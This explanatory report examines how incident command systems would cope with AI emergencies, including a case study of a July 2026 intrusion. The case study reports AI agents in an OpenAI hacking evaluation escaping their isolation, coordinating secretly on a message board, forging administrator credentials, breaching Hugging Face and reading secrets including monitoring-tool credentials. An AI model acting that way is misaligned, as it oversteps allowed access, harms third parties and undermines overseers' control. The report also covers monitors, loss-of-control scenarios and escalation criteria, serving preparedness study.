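# Incident Command for a Fast-Moving AI Emergency

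## What incident command is and why AI emergencies strain it

Incident command is a set of rules for who gives orders, who gets what information, and when to escalate a problem during an emergency. Fire services, police forces and disaster agencies all use some version of it. Researchers and government officials have recently begun to ask whether these rules would work in an AI emergency, in which an AI system may cause harm before the people with the power to stop it have met.

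The American version of incident command grew out of the 1970 California wildfires, which killed 16 people, destroyed 700 structures and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. According to FIRESCOPE's official timeline, *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, every agency cooperated as well as it could, but problems of communication and coordination hampered them all. *The History of ICS*, a retelling by the preparedness company Total Prepare, describes fire crews passing each other on the way to distant fires while nearer ones burned. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* lists several causes. Too many people reported to one supervisor, and agencies had incompatible radios, different structures and different words for the same things, and hardly planned together. In the Forest Service's view, the worst problem was probably that nobody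 had made the objectives clear.

In 1971 Congress gave the Forest Service money to design a better system. It joined with California's forestry department, the state's emergency office and the fire departments of Los Angeles, Ventura and Santa Barbara in a programme called FIRESCOPE (Firefighting Resources of California Organized for Potential Emergencies). The partners agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976 and tried parts of the system on real wildfires in 1978. By 1981 the major fire agencies of Southern California used it widely, and increasingly for incidents other than fires.

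### How the system works

The result was the Incident Command System (ICS), which puts one person, the incident commander, in overall charge. The commander sets the objectives, approves the plan and decides what the public hears. The remaining work is divided among four sections. Operations does the work at the front and takes most of the people. Planning gathers information, tracks available people and equipment, and drafts the plan. Logistics finds food, fuel, radios and medical care, and finance records hours, contracts and claims. The commander also has an information officer, a liaison officer for outside agencies, and a safety officer who may stop an unsafe act immediately.

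The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches a few basic rules of incident command in *Lesson 3* of its basic course. Each person reports to one supervisor. A supervisor usually oversees three to seven people; FEMA teaches five as the optimum but calls it a guideline. The commander sets specific, measurable objectives, and staff check results against them before writing the next plan. Each written plan covers one operational period, a fixed length of time that is often 12 or 24 hours. When command changes hands, the outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and everyone at the incident learns of the change.

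Suppose a driver reports a grass fire beside a highway and one engine responds. Its captain becomes the incident commander on arrival and, with a crew of four, does every incident command job, including setting the objective (keep the fire off the houses), directing the hoses, and asking for more water. Nobody writes anything down. Then the wind rises and five more engines arrive. A battalion chief takes over after a two-minute briefing, announces the change over the radio, and puts the captain in charge of operations so that the chief doesn't have to supervise six crews while talking to the county.

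An hour later a tanker truck carrying solvent overturns in the smoke. Police have to close the road, and a hazardous-materials team and the county health department have to deal with the solvent. The chief cannot give orders to the police, so the responsible agencies form a unified command, in which they agree on one set of objectives and one plan while each keeps its own authority. A planning chief writes the plan for the first 12 hours, and someone starts ordering meals. The same structure can grow much larger. With five people to each supervisor, five section or team leaders, 25 people below them and 125 below those make 155 people under one command, each with one boss.

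In the United States, a 2003 presidential directive led to the National Incident Management System, which has ICS at its core. FEMA first published the system in 2004 and revised it in 2008 and 2017, according to its *Course Introduction*. British responders divide command into a gold level for strategy, a silver level for tactics and a bronze level for work on the ground. Ministers and officials handle national crises in the COBR committee, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.

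### Command, coordination and legal authority

Much confusion in emergencies comes from mixing up command with related functions such as coordination. Command means giving orders to the people working on an incident. Coordination means finding resources and settling conflicts between incidents. If three fires need the same aircraft, someone has to decide which fire gets it, usually from an operations centre miles away, but that person does not tell the pilots where to drop the water. The Californians kept the two functions apart from the start. *History of ICS*, a trainer's account, traces ICS and the Multi-Agency Coordination System to different parts of one 1974 design study. In 1982 the partner agencies tested the coordination system in an exercise called Top Hat, which simulated several major wildfires burning at once at the height of the season. According to a FIRESCOPE history, the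 exercise proved the system vital to mutual aid.

ICS does not grant legal authority, which is the right to compel, such as by clearing a street, entering a building, or making a company switch something off. FEMA teaches that each agency keeps its own authority, responsibility and accountability under unified command. According to FEMA's *Incident Management Handbook* (2017), the agency coordinates federal support but does not take over local incident command, and the disaster declarations that release federal help rest on a statute, the Stafford Act.

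Responders to a wildfire seldom find that they are well organised but lack the legal power to act, because the fire chief and the police already hold the powers they are likely to need. In an AI emergency, this problem would appear immediately, because a government could name a commander, fill all four sections and write a sound plan, but still be unable to make a developer shut down a model unless a law gave it that power.

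### What counts as an AI emergency

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or threatens severe harm and the time left to prevent it is shorter than normal decision procedures take. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants for a year does real harm, but it is not an emergency because regulators and courts have time to deal with it through ordinary procedures. Three scenarios meet the definition.

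One is deliberate misuse at scale, where people use a working AI system to cause one terrible harm or a great many lesser ones. *GAO* (Carey, 2026), an article for fire crews, reported that four major chatbots had produced plans for mass-casualty and power-grid attacks when the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, tested them. Carrying out an attack takes much more than a plan, and the tests do not establish that the plans would work. They do mean that a fire department may one day face an attack that a chatbot helped to design.

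Another is the malfunction of a widely used system. If thousands of hospitals, banks and utilities rely on the same model, a fault in it reaches all of them at once, and no neighbouring county has spare capacity to lend. Danger can also come from interactions between systems. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, describes many AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) competing for resources and draining energy or financial liquidity before a person can step in.

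The gravest scenario is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control and regaining control is very costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher takes this definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report and argues that responders need a plan for the very costly case, but that no response plan helps in the impossible one. The useful work there is to harden infrastructure beforehand so that regaining control becomes possible, even if very costly.

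US agencies have set a much lower bar for a related event, the "control incident". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines it as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach the limits its operator set. An unauthorised payment can qualify. Control incidents will therefore be far more common than loss of control in the full sense, and most will need a company's own engineers rather than a national commander. The document uses "super intelligence" or "SI" throughout because a September 2026 executive order made that the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

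NIST, the standards institute, had drawn a broader division a few months earlier. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on 14 May 2026, proposed two working categories. "AI cybersecurity incidents" are attacks on AI, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or feeding it hostile inputs. "AI-induced incidents" are harms that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, from help with a bioweapon to an operational failure in critical infrastructure.

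Where responders start depends on whether someone has attacked an AI company or AI has caused the harm. An attack on an AI company is a kind of cyberattack, which the United States has covered since 2016 with its National Cyber Incident Response Plan. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, notes that a draft update came out in December 2024. In such an attack, the company is a victim and wants help. Where AI causes the harm, the company may be the source of the trouble, the victims may be people who have never heard of it, and the harm may have nothing to do with computers. All three emergency scenarios are mainly of this second kind. An event can also belong to both categories. If an attacker hijacks an agent through hostile inputs and the agent then damages a third party's systems, two sets of responders may each have reason to think the event is theirs.

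### Government preparedness since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early statement of what governments would need. It covers three hypothetical cases: a company loses control of a model that is speeding up its own AI research, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and users strip the safeguards from a publicly released model to develop biological weapons. For each case, it examines whether the US government would notice, whether the news would reach the right people, and whether those people could act.

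The weak points the paper found are mostly mundane. Company employees would see the warning signs first, but the reporting rules then in force covered the results of formal safety tests, so an alarming discovery made during ordinary development might never reach Washington. A junior official who did receive a warning might not know whom to tell. A senior official might hear that a model had become very good at AI research and not see why that was a security matter. In the two cases that centered on model weights, nobody could recall the weights once they were out. Wasil and colleagues offered the cases as illustrations and gave no probabilities, so their argument depends on these outcomes being plausible enough to plan for. They made ten recommendations, including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline, an emergency preparedness office, written plans with triggers, drills and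 a clearer division of duties among agencies.

Some of this has happened. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine and gave NIST the lead, including on the "fly-away kits" that response teams carry to a site. More than 400 people came to the May 2026 workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin announcing the workshop report, lists the institute's next tasks: revising its cybersecurity response guidelines, creating new resources for model developers, and clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The October key practices already recommend that developers score the severity of incidents, run drills and notify the government, but they are voluntary and meant mainly for the organisations that train and test the models.

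Researchers have planned for the worst case in more detail. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, sets out a framework that Gruetzemacher describes as centred on organisational readiness and coordination among many parties. Gruetzemacher also calls a 2025 playbook from Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, the most thorough and specific plan up to that point.

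There is less of a record on the government side. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, but the list covers areas for monitoring and prevention and does not say who commands. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, judged in 2025 that governments were underprepared for a major AI incident within one to three years. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites this finding and suggests that companies give governments their own worked-out accident scenarios to use in plans and exercises. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, notes that California, New York and the EU require companies to report AI incidents, but adds that "reporting is not response" and that no US federal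 plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Reviewers have begun to assess governments' preparation, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades states on, among other things, whether an emergency plan covers AI and whether they have run an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024.

### Five strains on a scheme designed for fires

By the early 1980s, the makers of ICS were arguing that the same five functions would serve for floods, chemical spills, aircraft crashes and earthquakes, even though tactics would differ. Decades of use on those hazards support their view. But AI emergencies lack most of the features those hazards share, which are that they happen in a particular place, in plain view, and that public agencies respond to them largely with their own equipment.

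Speed is the most obvious problem. Under ICS, responders write a plan, carry it out for 12 or 24 hours, measure the results, and write the next one. An AI agent that takes one action a second takes 43,200 in a 12-hour period. Wasil and colleagues supposed that a government might have only days or weeks to respond, and sketched what it should do in the first 48 hours. Gruetzemacher thinks some kinds of loss of control could happen too fast for people to make decisions, and for accidental cases wants automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. No catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, so these are guesses. ICS starts fast because the captain of the first fire engine to arrive acts without asking anyone. In an AI emergency, the closest equivalent to that captain is an engineer at the company, who holds no public office and may not think of the problem as an emergency.

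An AI emergency also has no physical scene. ICS has a command post, a staging area and a check-in desk, and FEMA's rule that the organisation with primary responsibility establishes command is easy to apply to a fire, because a fire happens in a particular county. A model may run in several data centres for users in a hundred countries, and copies of its weights may sit on machines nobody knows about, so responders cannot contain the incident by closing off an area. Cyber responders and epidemiologists have worked without a scene for years, and planners can borrow from both. Copying is the harder problem, because a copy that escapes can start the incident again somewhere else. The October key practices therefore tell developers to watch closely for any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored.

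In an AI emergency, private companies hold the evidence and the controls. Firefighters can see smoke and bring their own water, but officials facing a misbehaving model depend on its developer for the logs, for people who can read them, and usually for the means to shut it down. The key practices make the operator responsible for collecting and retaining the evidence and for building the means to block or terminate an agent. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, one private company owned the intruding models and another owned the systems they entered. A developer in that position is the best-informed responder but may also be at fault, with lawyers and shareholders to consider, and a commander has to rely on its account before anyone can check it.

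Responders may also not know whether AI caused the emergency. A fire commander can put out a blaze and leave its cause to investigators, but in an AI emergency the suspected cause decides which agency leads, which law applies and which systems are worth shutting off. A power cut that follows an AI failure looks at first like any other power cut, and a chatbot's part in planning an attack may surface only when somebody reads the chat logs. Wasil and colleagues imagine a pathogen that an AI system designed and disguised as a natural outbreak. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) nonetheless makes whether AI was a causal factor the first question in its eight-part test for raising an incident internationally. That is sensible for sorting reports but awkward in the first hours of a crisis, when often nobody knows the answer. NIST, NSA and CISA make a finer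 distinction. They treat an agent that acts on an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, which makes the event primarily something other than a control incident. Establishing that could take days of forensic work. The practical course is to choose who takes command at the start based on visible effects, and to allow command to move once the cause is clearer.

Last, the responders may rely on the technology that has failed. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) counted 1,179 AI-enabled products available to American emergency managers, covering preparedness, response and recovery. The figure measures supply, so it is weak evidence of how many agencies have bought the products or rely on them in a crisis. Domestic Preparedness' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, by two practising emergency and continuity planners, urges managers to stay able to do the work by hand and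 notes that many of the most robust AI tools need a network connection to a cloud service. Containment makes the problem worse because it can disable the systems these tools need. Gruetzemacher's measures for serious loss of control range from cutting network segments to denying computing power and, at the extreme, shutting down the electricity supply. A commander who orders them may also shut off the planning section's maps, forecasts and resource lists.

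## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of response

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, while OpenAI was testing them inside its own research systems. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model finds and exploits security flaws, and OpenAI had left off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet and, without human direction, searched other companies' servers for the test's answers.

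The damage was limited. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server processes that handle uploaded datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected passwords and keys for several internal services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models it hosts. The case fits the federal definition of a control incident better than it fits loss of control, because both companies could still shut the agents out once they knew about them. The case is useful here because both companies published dated accounts, parts of them timed to the minute, so an outsider can follow who noticed what, whom they told, and who could have stopped the agents.

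### The early signs

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on an internal OpenAI server asking whether any other agent had it. OpenAI had set up the server so that agents could download software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the server into an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet from runs that should have had no access. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board, along with some of the forbidden internet access. In its account of those weeks, OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told.

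A second sign came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders correctly traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The agents were supposed to attack a target inside the test, but the responders had found them working on the company's own server. Still, that advice probably seemed more reasonable at the time than it does now. Models in a hacking test will set off alerts that look like hacking, and a responder may well take one as a sign that the test is working.

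Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and it went down. Engineers trying to restore it the next day found an administrator account that no employee had created, and at 19:50 UTC they opened a security incident. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 on 6 July. The same day they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.

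This was a quick response to a compromised server, with the machine rebuilt less than five and a half hours after the team opened the incident. Other staff had seen the message board, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the board and its significance "were not apparent to the leaders responsible" for the 5 July response. They wiped the board only as a side effect of the rebuild. So they repaired the flaw and sent back much the same agents with the same tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. An agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, less than two days after the new server came up.

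OpenAI had no handover between commanders of the kind ICS requires, because the May team, the June on-call staff and the July leaders each dealt with what looked like a separate event.

### The intrusion

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs. The first dates from 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last from 14:14 on 13 July, according to the company's timeline as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents spent most of the first two of those four and a half days preparing, by hunting for leaked credentials and setting up a base on another company's cloud service. Hugging Face estimates that they were inside its own infrastructure for roughly two and a half days. This is consistent with OpenAI's table of events, in which the first Hugging Face server gave up internal secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, about 58 hours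 before the last recovered action. Accounts of the incident sometimes mix up the two durations, and Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face had to correct the campaign's duration after publishing.

The agents' activity varied widely from day to day. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily counts of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 actions, so 11 July accounts for 44% of the total. The agents averaged one action every 11 seconds that day, far slower than a machine could manage but much too fast for a person to review each step. They went from running code in a single worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. A commander who started a 12-hour plan when the first command ran would have reached the end of it at about the time the agents finished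 gaining that access.

Published accounts differ slightly on when Hugging Face's detection system, which uses language models to sort real warnings from routine noise, flagged the break-in. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on Saturday 11 July. Both could be true if the system raised signals over the weekend and people acted on them on Monday. One of the company's fixes suggests this is what happened, since a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

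Once its staff were at work, Hugging Face closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know whose agents had carried out the intrusion or which model ran them.

### How the two companies found out

After reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. That was a sensible question for a customer, and OpenAI had no alert that would have prompted a different one. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own network, where they had held forged administrator credentials since 13 July.

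OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and took full control of one of the underlying machines.

The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server in its evidence. OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack by asking for help with the cleanup, a detail that Willison (2026) calls his favourite in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

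OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the intrusion on 21 July, but stopping the model behind most of the activity took longer. Its staff reported every run of that family of models shut down by 23 July and ended all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July they found and shut down one more version of the family, which had been little used. Even with full control of its own machines, OpenAI needed nine days after finding its link to the intrusion to account for every copy it knew of.

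### What the gaps measure

The table sets out the main intervals, in UTC where the companies gave a time.

| From | To | Gap | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: a team sees odd behaviour | 5 July: security incident opened | About 40 days | How long a warning existed inside OpenAI without reaching the people who led the response |
| 27 June: alert, staff let the run continue | 5 July: security incident opened | 8 days | The cost of one decision not to stop |
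| 8 July, 00:06: agents back on the internet | 19 July, 12:03: OpenAI's own alert | 11.5 days | How long OpenAI did not know its agents were out |
| 11 July, 04:38: first Hugging Face secrets exposed | 13 July, 14:14: last recovered action | 2.4 days | How long the agents were inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses | 20 July: link found | 4 days | How long two companies worked on one incident without knowing it |
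| 19 July, 12:03: alert | 19 July, 17:37: first runs stopped | 5 h 34 min | How long OpenAI took to get from an alert to a halt |
| 20 July: link found | 21 July: public admission | 1 day | How long OpenAI took to tell the public |

The first two gaps were failures of information. OpenAI's employees had noticed the behaviour, and by 27 June its security responders could describe it accurately, but neither finding reached the people deciding whether to restart. If those leaders had known that agents had been coordinating and slipping onto the internet for six weeks, they would have had good reason to ask whether they needed to contain the agents rather than the server. They might have restarted anyway, since companies in a race have strong reasons to keep testing. But the July intrusion came out of runs that resumed on 7 July, so holding those runs back would have prevented it, though not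 necessarily a later one.

The gap of 11.5 days was a detection failure. Nobody at OpenAI knew what was happening, so nobody could escalate it. The company already used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running them on these evaluations. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing (one noted that its plan was "arguably unauthorized"). But OpenAI made this judgement after using its investigation to improve its monitors on this kind of behaviour, and they may not work as well on a different kind of incident.

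The four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the discovery of the link are harder to assign. OpenAI had logs of what its agents had done, and Hugging Face had evidence of where some of the traffic had come from, so the information existed but was split between them. But OpenAI would have had to suspect itself before it could offer its logs on 17 July, and it had detected nothing to make it suspicious. I would attribute most of this gap to detection, and the rest to the lack of any routine by which an AI developer checks its own runs when somebody reports an attack by unidentified agents.

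The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of internal accounts, and responders had to trace it back to ExploitGym before they knew what to switch off, so the five and a half hours that day were neither kind of failure. OpenAI is now building tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, which suggests that its responders lacked them that afternoon.

Most of the evidence for the early warnings comes from OpenAI itself. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also analysed the incident, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes both the missed warnings and the response.

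### Commercial models that would not help

Hugging Face's staff needed to go through a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done. They first turned to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, an obstacle that few response plans would have listed. The work required submitting large quantities of real attack commands, and the filters could not distinguish a company investigating a break-in from a criminal planning one.

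The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. With it, they finished in hours an analysis that they thought would normally take days. Because they ran the model on their own machines, the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the model was Chinese, so an American company needed a Chinese product to investigate an attack by another American company.

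Hugging Face did not present this as a case against safety filters, and loosening them would not easily fix the problem, because a filter that let through anyone claiming to be a responder would let attackers through too. The provider has to know who is asking, which it can only establish in advance. OpenAI runs a programme that gives approved security teams wider use of its models, and it admitted Hugging Face after the intrusion. Hugging Face advises choosing and testing a capable model that can run in-house before anything goes wrong. That is easier for a company with its own computing hardware than for a county hospital.

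This matters to an incident commander because the planning section's main tool may refuse a task just when it is needed. Hugging Face found a substitute because its business involves choosing among models.

### Which officials knew

Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, but did not name them or give the date of the report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* adds that the company did not know who was responsible when it made the report, and that it was unclear afterwards whether it would withdraw the complaint.

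OpenAI's description of its response covers executives, outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, the two research groups, Hugging Face and JFrog, but mentions no government body. An outsider therefore cannot tell from this account whether OpenAI informed any agency before its public announcement on 21 July.

The first visible federal reaction came two days after that announcement. On 23 July Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face*, reported that the White House was monitoring the incident, and on the same day the FBI declined to comment to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

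California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. It is unclear from the remark whether "the start" meant the intrusion, the disclosure or the admission, or who told him. OpenAI may have had no duty to tell him, because in the state's view the hack fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Bonta later subpoenaed the company, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported, and sued it in November over what he called a lack of safeguards, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI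 over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

Those steps are for assigning blame. Neither company's account describes an official taking part in a decision to stop the agents. An agency that had received reports of both OpenAI's 5 July incident and the Hugging Face intrusion might have noticed that each involved autonomous agents and put the companies in touch a few days sooner. That is a guess, and it assumes that one analyst was reading both reports.

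### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI conceded in August that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Its technical report of 26 August says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its shorter summary of the same date says they "should have".

The company is adding rules for misbehaving models to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The rules will specify which behaviours staff must escalate. The examples, which closely match the events of the spring, are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security. The rules will also specify which teams must respond and who may pause or end a run, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must already pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes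 that the alert is false.

The restart rule may prove the most valuable of these. Emergency plans tend to focus on who can stop something, but OpenAI's responders promptly cut off the evaluations' access to the server on 5 July. The harm followed from restarting on 7 July without asking what the agents had been doing. OpenAI does not say in its account of those days who approved the restart. Since the incident, it has cleared workloads to resume one at a time, and it did not automatically readmit even the lower-risk cyber tests.

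OpenAI described much of this as still in development, and it has not published the triggers. It also said the earlier confusion arose because the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either a safety incident or a security incident, so no one in particular was responsible for it. Rules alone may not fix that problem. Better monitoring will help with gaps like the 11.5 days in July when OpenAI saw nothing, but it would have done little on 27 June, when responders received and understood the alert and the run still continued.

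## Recognising an emergency and raising the alarm

A report of something odd usually passes through several people before anyone declares an emergency. A technician notices the problem and checks that it is real. A supervisor decides whether to tell anyone else, a manager decides whether to call the government, and an official works out which colleague has the power to act. Any of them can decide the problem is ordinary and stop there, as OpenAI's on-call staff did on 27 June. Escalation criteria are conditions, written in advance, that oblige a person to pass the report on or declare an emergency, whatever they think of it.

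Useful criteria cover how severe the harm is or could become, how fast it is spreading, whether it can be undone, how sure people are of the cause, and how many organisations it has reached. They also have to be simple enough for a tired person to apply, such as "Call the security director if three customers report the same fault within an hour." The EU's AI Act is harder to apply, as Gomez and colleagues point out in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, because one of its definitions of a serious incident is a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and a duty engineer cannot establish a breach of law during a night shift. EU rules for banks are easier to use because they classify failures in critical IT services by numerical thresholds, such as more than 100,000 clients affected or more than 24 hours of disruption.

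### The American severity scale

US federal agencies rate cyber incidents from 0 to 5. The wording below for levels 1 to 5 condenses CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*.

| Level | What raters expect | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0, baseline | An unsubstantiated or inconsequential event | Ordinary handling |
| 1, low | Unlikely to affect public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence | The affected organisation copes, with routine help if it wants it |
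| 2, medium | May affect one of these | The same |
| 3, high | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on one of these | A "significant cyber incident": overstretched agencies must use enhanced procedures, and the government may form a unified coordination group |
| 4, severe | Likely to have a significant impact | The same as level 3 |
| 5, emergency | An imminent threat to large-scale critical infrastructure, the security of government or people's lives | The same as level 3 |

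The plan adds new duties only when an incident moves from level 2 to level 3. From level 3 up, agencies that cannot cope with their normal staff need dedicated leaders, people and facilities for the incident, and the coordination group brings the responding agencies together. Levels 4 and 5 signal more urgency and call for more senior people. The plan gives the company involved no duties at any level. The company joins the group only if it wishes, and the plan's drafters expected the government to learn of most serious incidents through voluntary reports.

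The scoring method behind the scale is worth copying. Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023), the affected agency reports what it can see, such as what information it lost and how hard recovery will be. Federal analysts then judge who the attacker is, how far other sectors depend on the damaged system, and what could happen next. This division is useful because a technician can tell what has broken but usually doesn't know how many other organisations rely on it.

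Severity numbers can mislead because the scales run in different directions. On FEMA's activation scale for physical disasters, which the plan sets beside the cyber scale, level 1 is the worst, the reverse of the cyber scale. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also gives the number 1 to its gravest category, a national cyber emergency. If a British official rang Washington to report a catastrophe as "a category one", the person answering could take it for a minor incident. Callers should identify the category or level by name and leave out the number.

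### Eight questions for an AI incident

The American scale was built for cyberattacks. Gomez and colleagues, most of them at the research programme Arcadia Impact, developed criteria for deciding when a country should involve other countries in an AI incident. They collected 27 possible criteria from AI law, incident databases, and the rules for health, finance, nuclear power and cybersecurity, and reduced them to eight. A responder works through the eight in order, then escalates the incident, sends an alert, or discards it.

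The responder first asks whether AI was a cause. If confidence in the answer is low, the incident stays in the process while somebody gathers evidence. The responder then checks whether the incident falls in a field that the law excludes, such as defence. The researchers propose no exclusions.

Then come three triggers that send an incident straight to escalation without any confirmed harm:

- an AI system has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
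- someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model, and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained;
- the developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

The case for raising the alarm before harm is proven is that there is little time to intervene, the likely damage is severe and perhaps permanent, and no single party can see both the cause and the effect. A developer can discover that its weights were stolen and never learn that someone died as a result. California's SB 53 nevertheless counts the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury.

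If an incident meets none of the triggers, responders search for related cases. They count incidents together if they share a technical fault within about 30 days, involve a similar kind of use within 60 days, or show similar behaviour in different models within 90 days. The windows lengthen because links between different companies' products take longer to spot. Responders then look for harm in any of ten categories, from physical injury to damage to democratic norms, and rate each on a five-point scale. They escalate the incident if any category rates a 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic").

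Below that level, escalation depends on whether the harm crosses borders. Confirmed harm in two countries is enough to escalate. If harm is still spreading along a path that leads abroad, the incident escalates when stopping it requires action in another country or when the damage cannot be undone. Otherwise, it produces an alert.

The seventh question, for harm that has stopped spreading, is whether permanent damage in one country has consequences elsewhere. To answer it, responders consider whether anyone can halt the process, regain control of the system, restore its technical state and repair the wider damage, in that order. For each step, they estimate the share that nobody can recover, from 0 to 1, using the worst figure that fits the first reports. If control is permanently lost, both later steps score 1. The last question covers near misses that other developers' systems could repeat.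 These trigger an alert.

Gomez and colleagues tried the test on ten real cases. Five escalated, two produced alerts and three were discarded. They discarded one case, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets, under a military exclusion that does not appear in their criteria. They also give two different reasons why the mass production of sexualised deepfakes by Grok, xAI's chatbot, escalated. In one passage, the images reached the severity threshold when counted together. In another, they never got past level 3 and escalated because the harm had crossed borders. The researchers both wrote the criteria and judged the cases, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have decided differently.

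The larger problem in an emergency is that speed has little effect on the rating. The researchers considered making speed a separate criterion but included it in the question about borders, because they judged that it affects urgency but not whether to escalate. The American scale also leaves speed out, apart from the word "imminent" at level 5. Two incidents that each affect ten hospitals would get the same rating on either system, even if one will reach a thousand by tomorrow night and the other is already fading.

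### Time available and time needed

Between detecting an emergency and the point where the harm becomes irreversible, people have to verify the report, pass it upward, authorise a response and carry it out. If these steps together take longer than the time available, the normal procedure fails even if everyone does their job well.

Suppose that a faulty AI agent is corrupting hospital records and the number of hospitals affected doubles every six hours. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Engineers notice when it has reached 10 hospitals. Recovery teams can cope with 1,000, and beyond that some patients will come to permanent harm. The time available is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left:

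time available = 6 hours × log₂(1,000 ÷ 10) ≈ 40 hours

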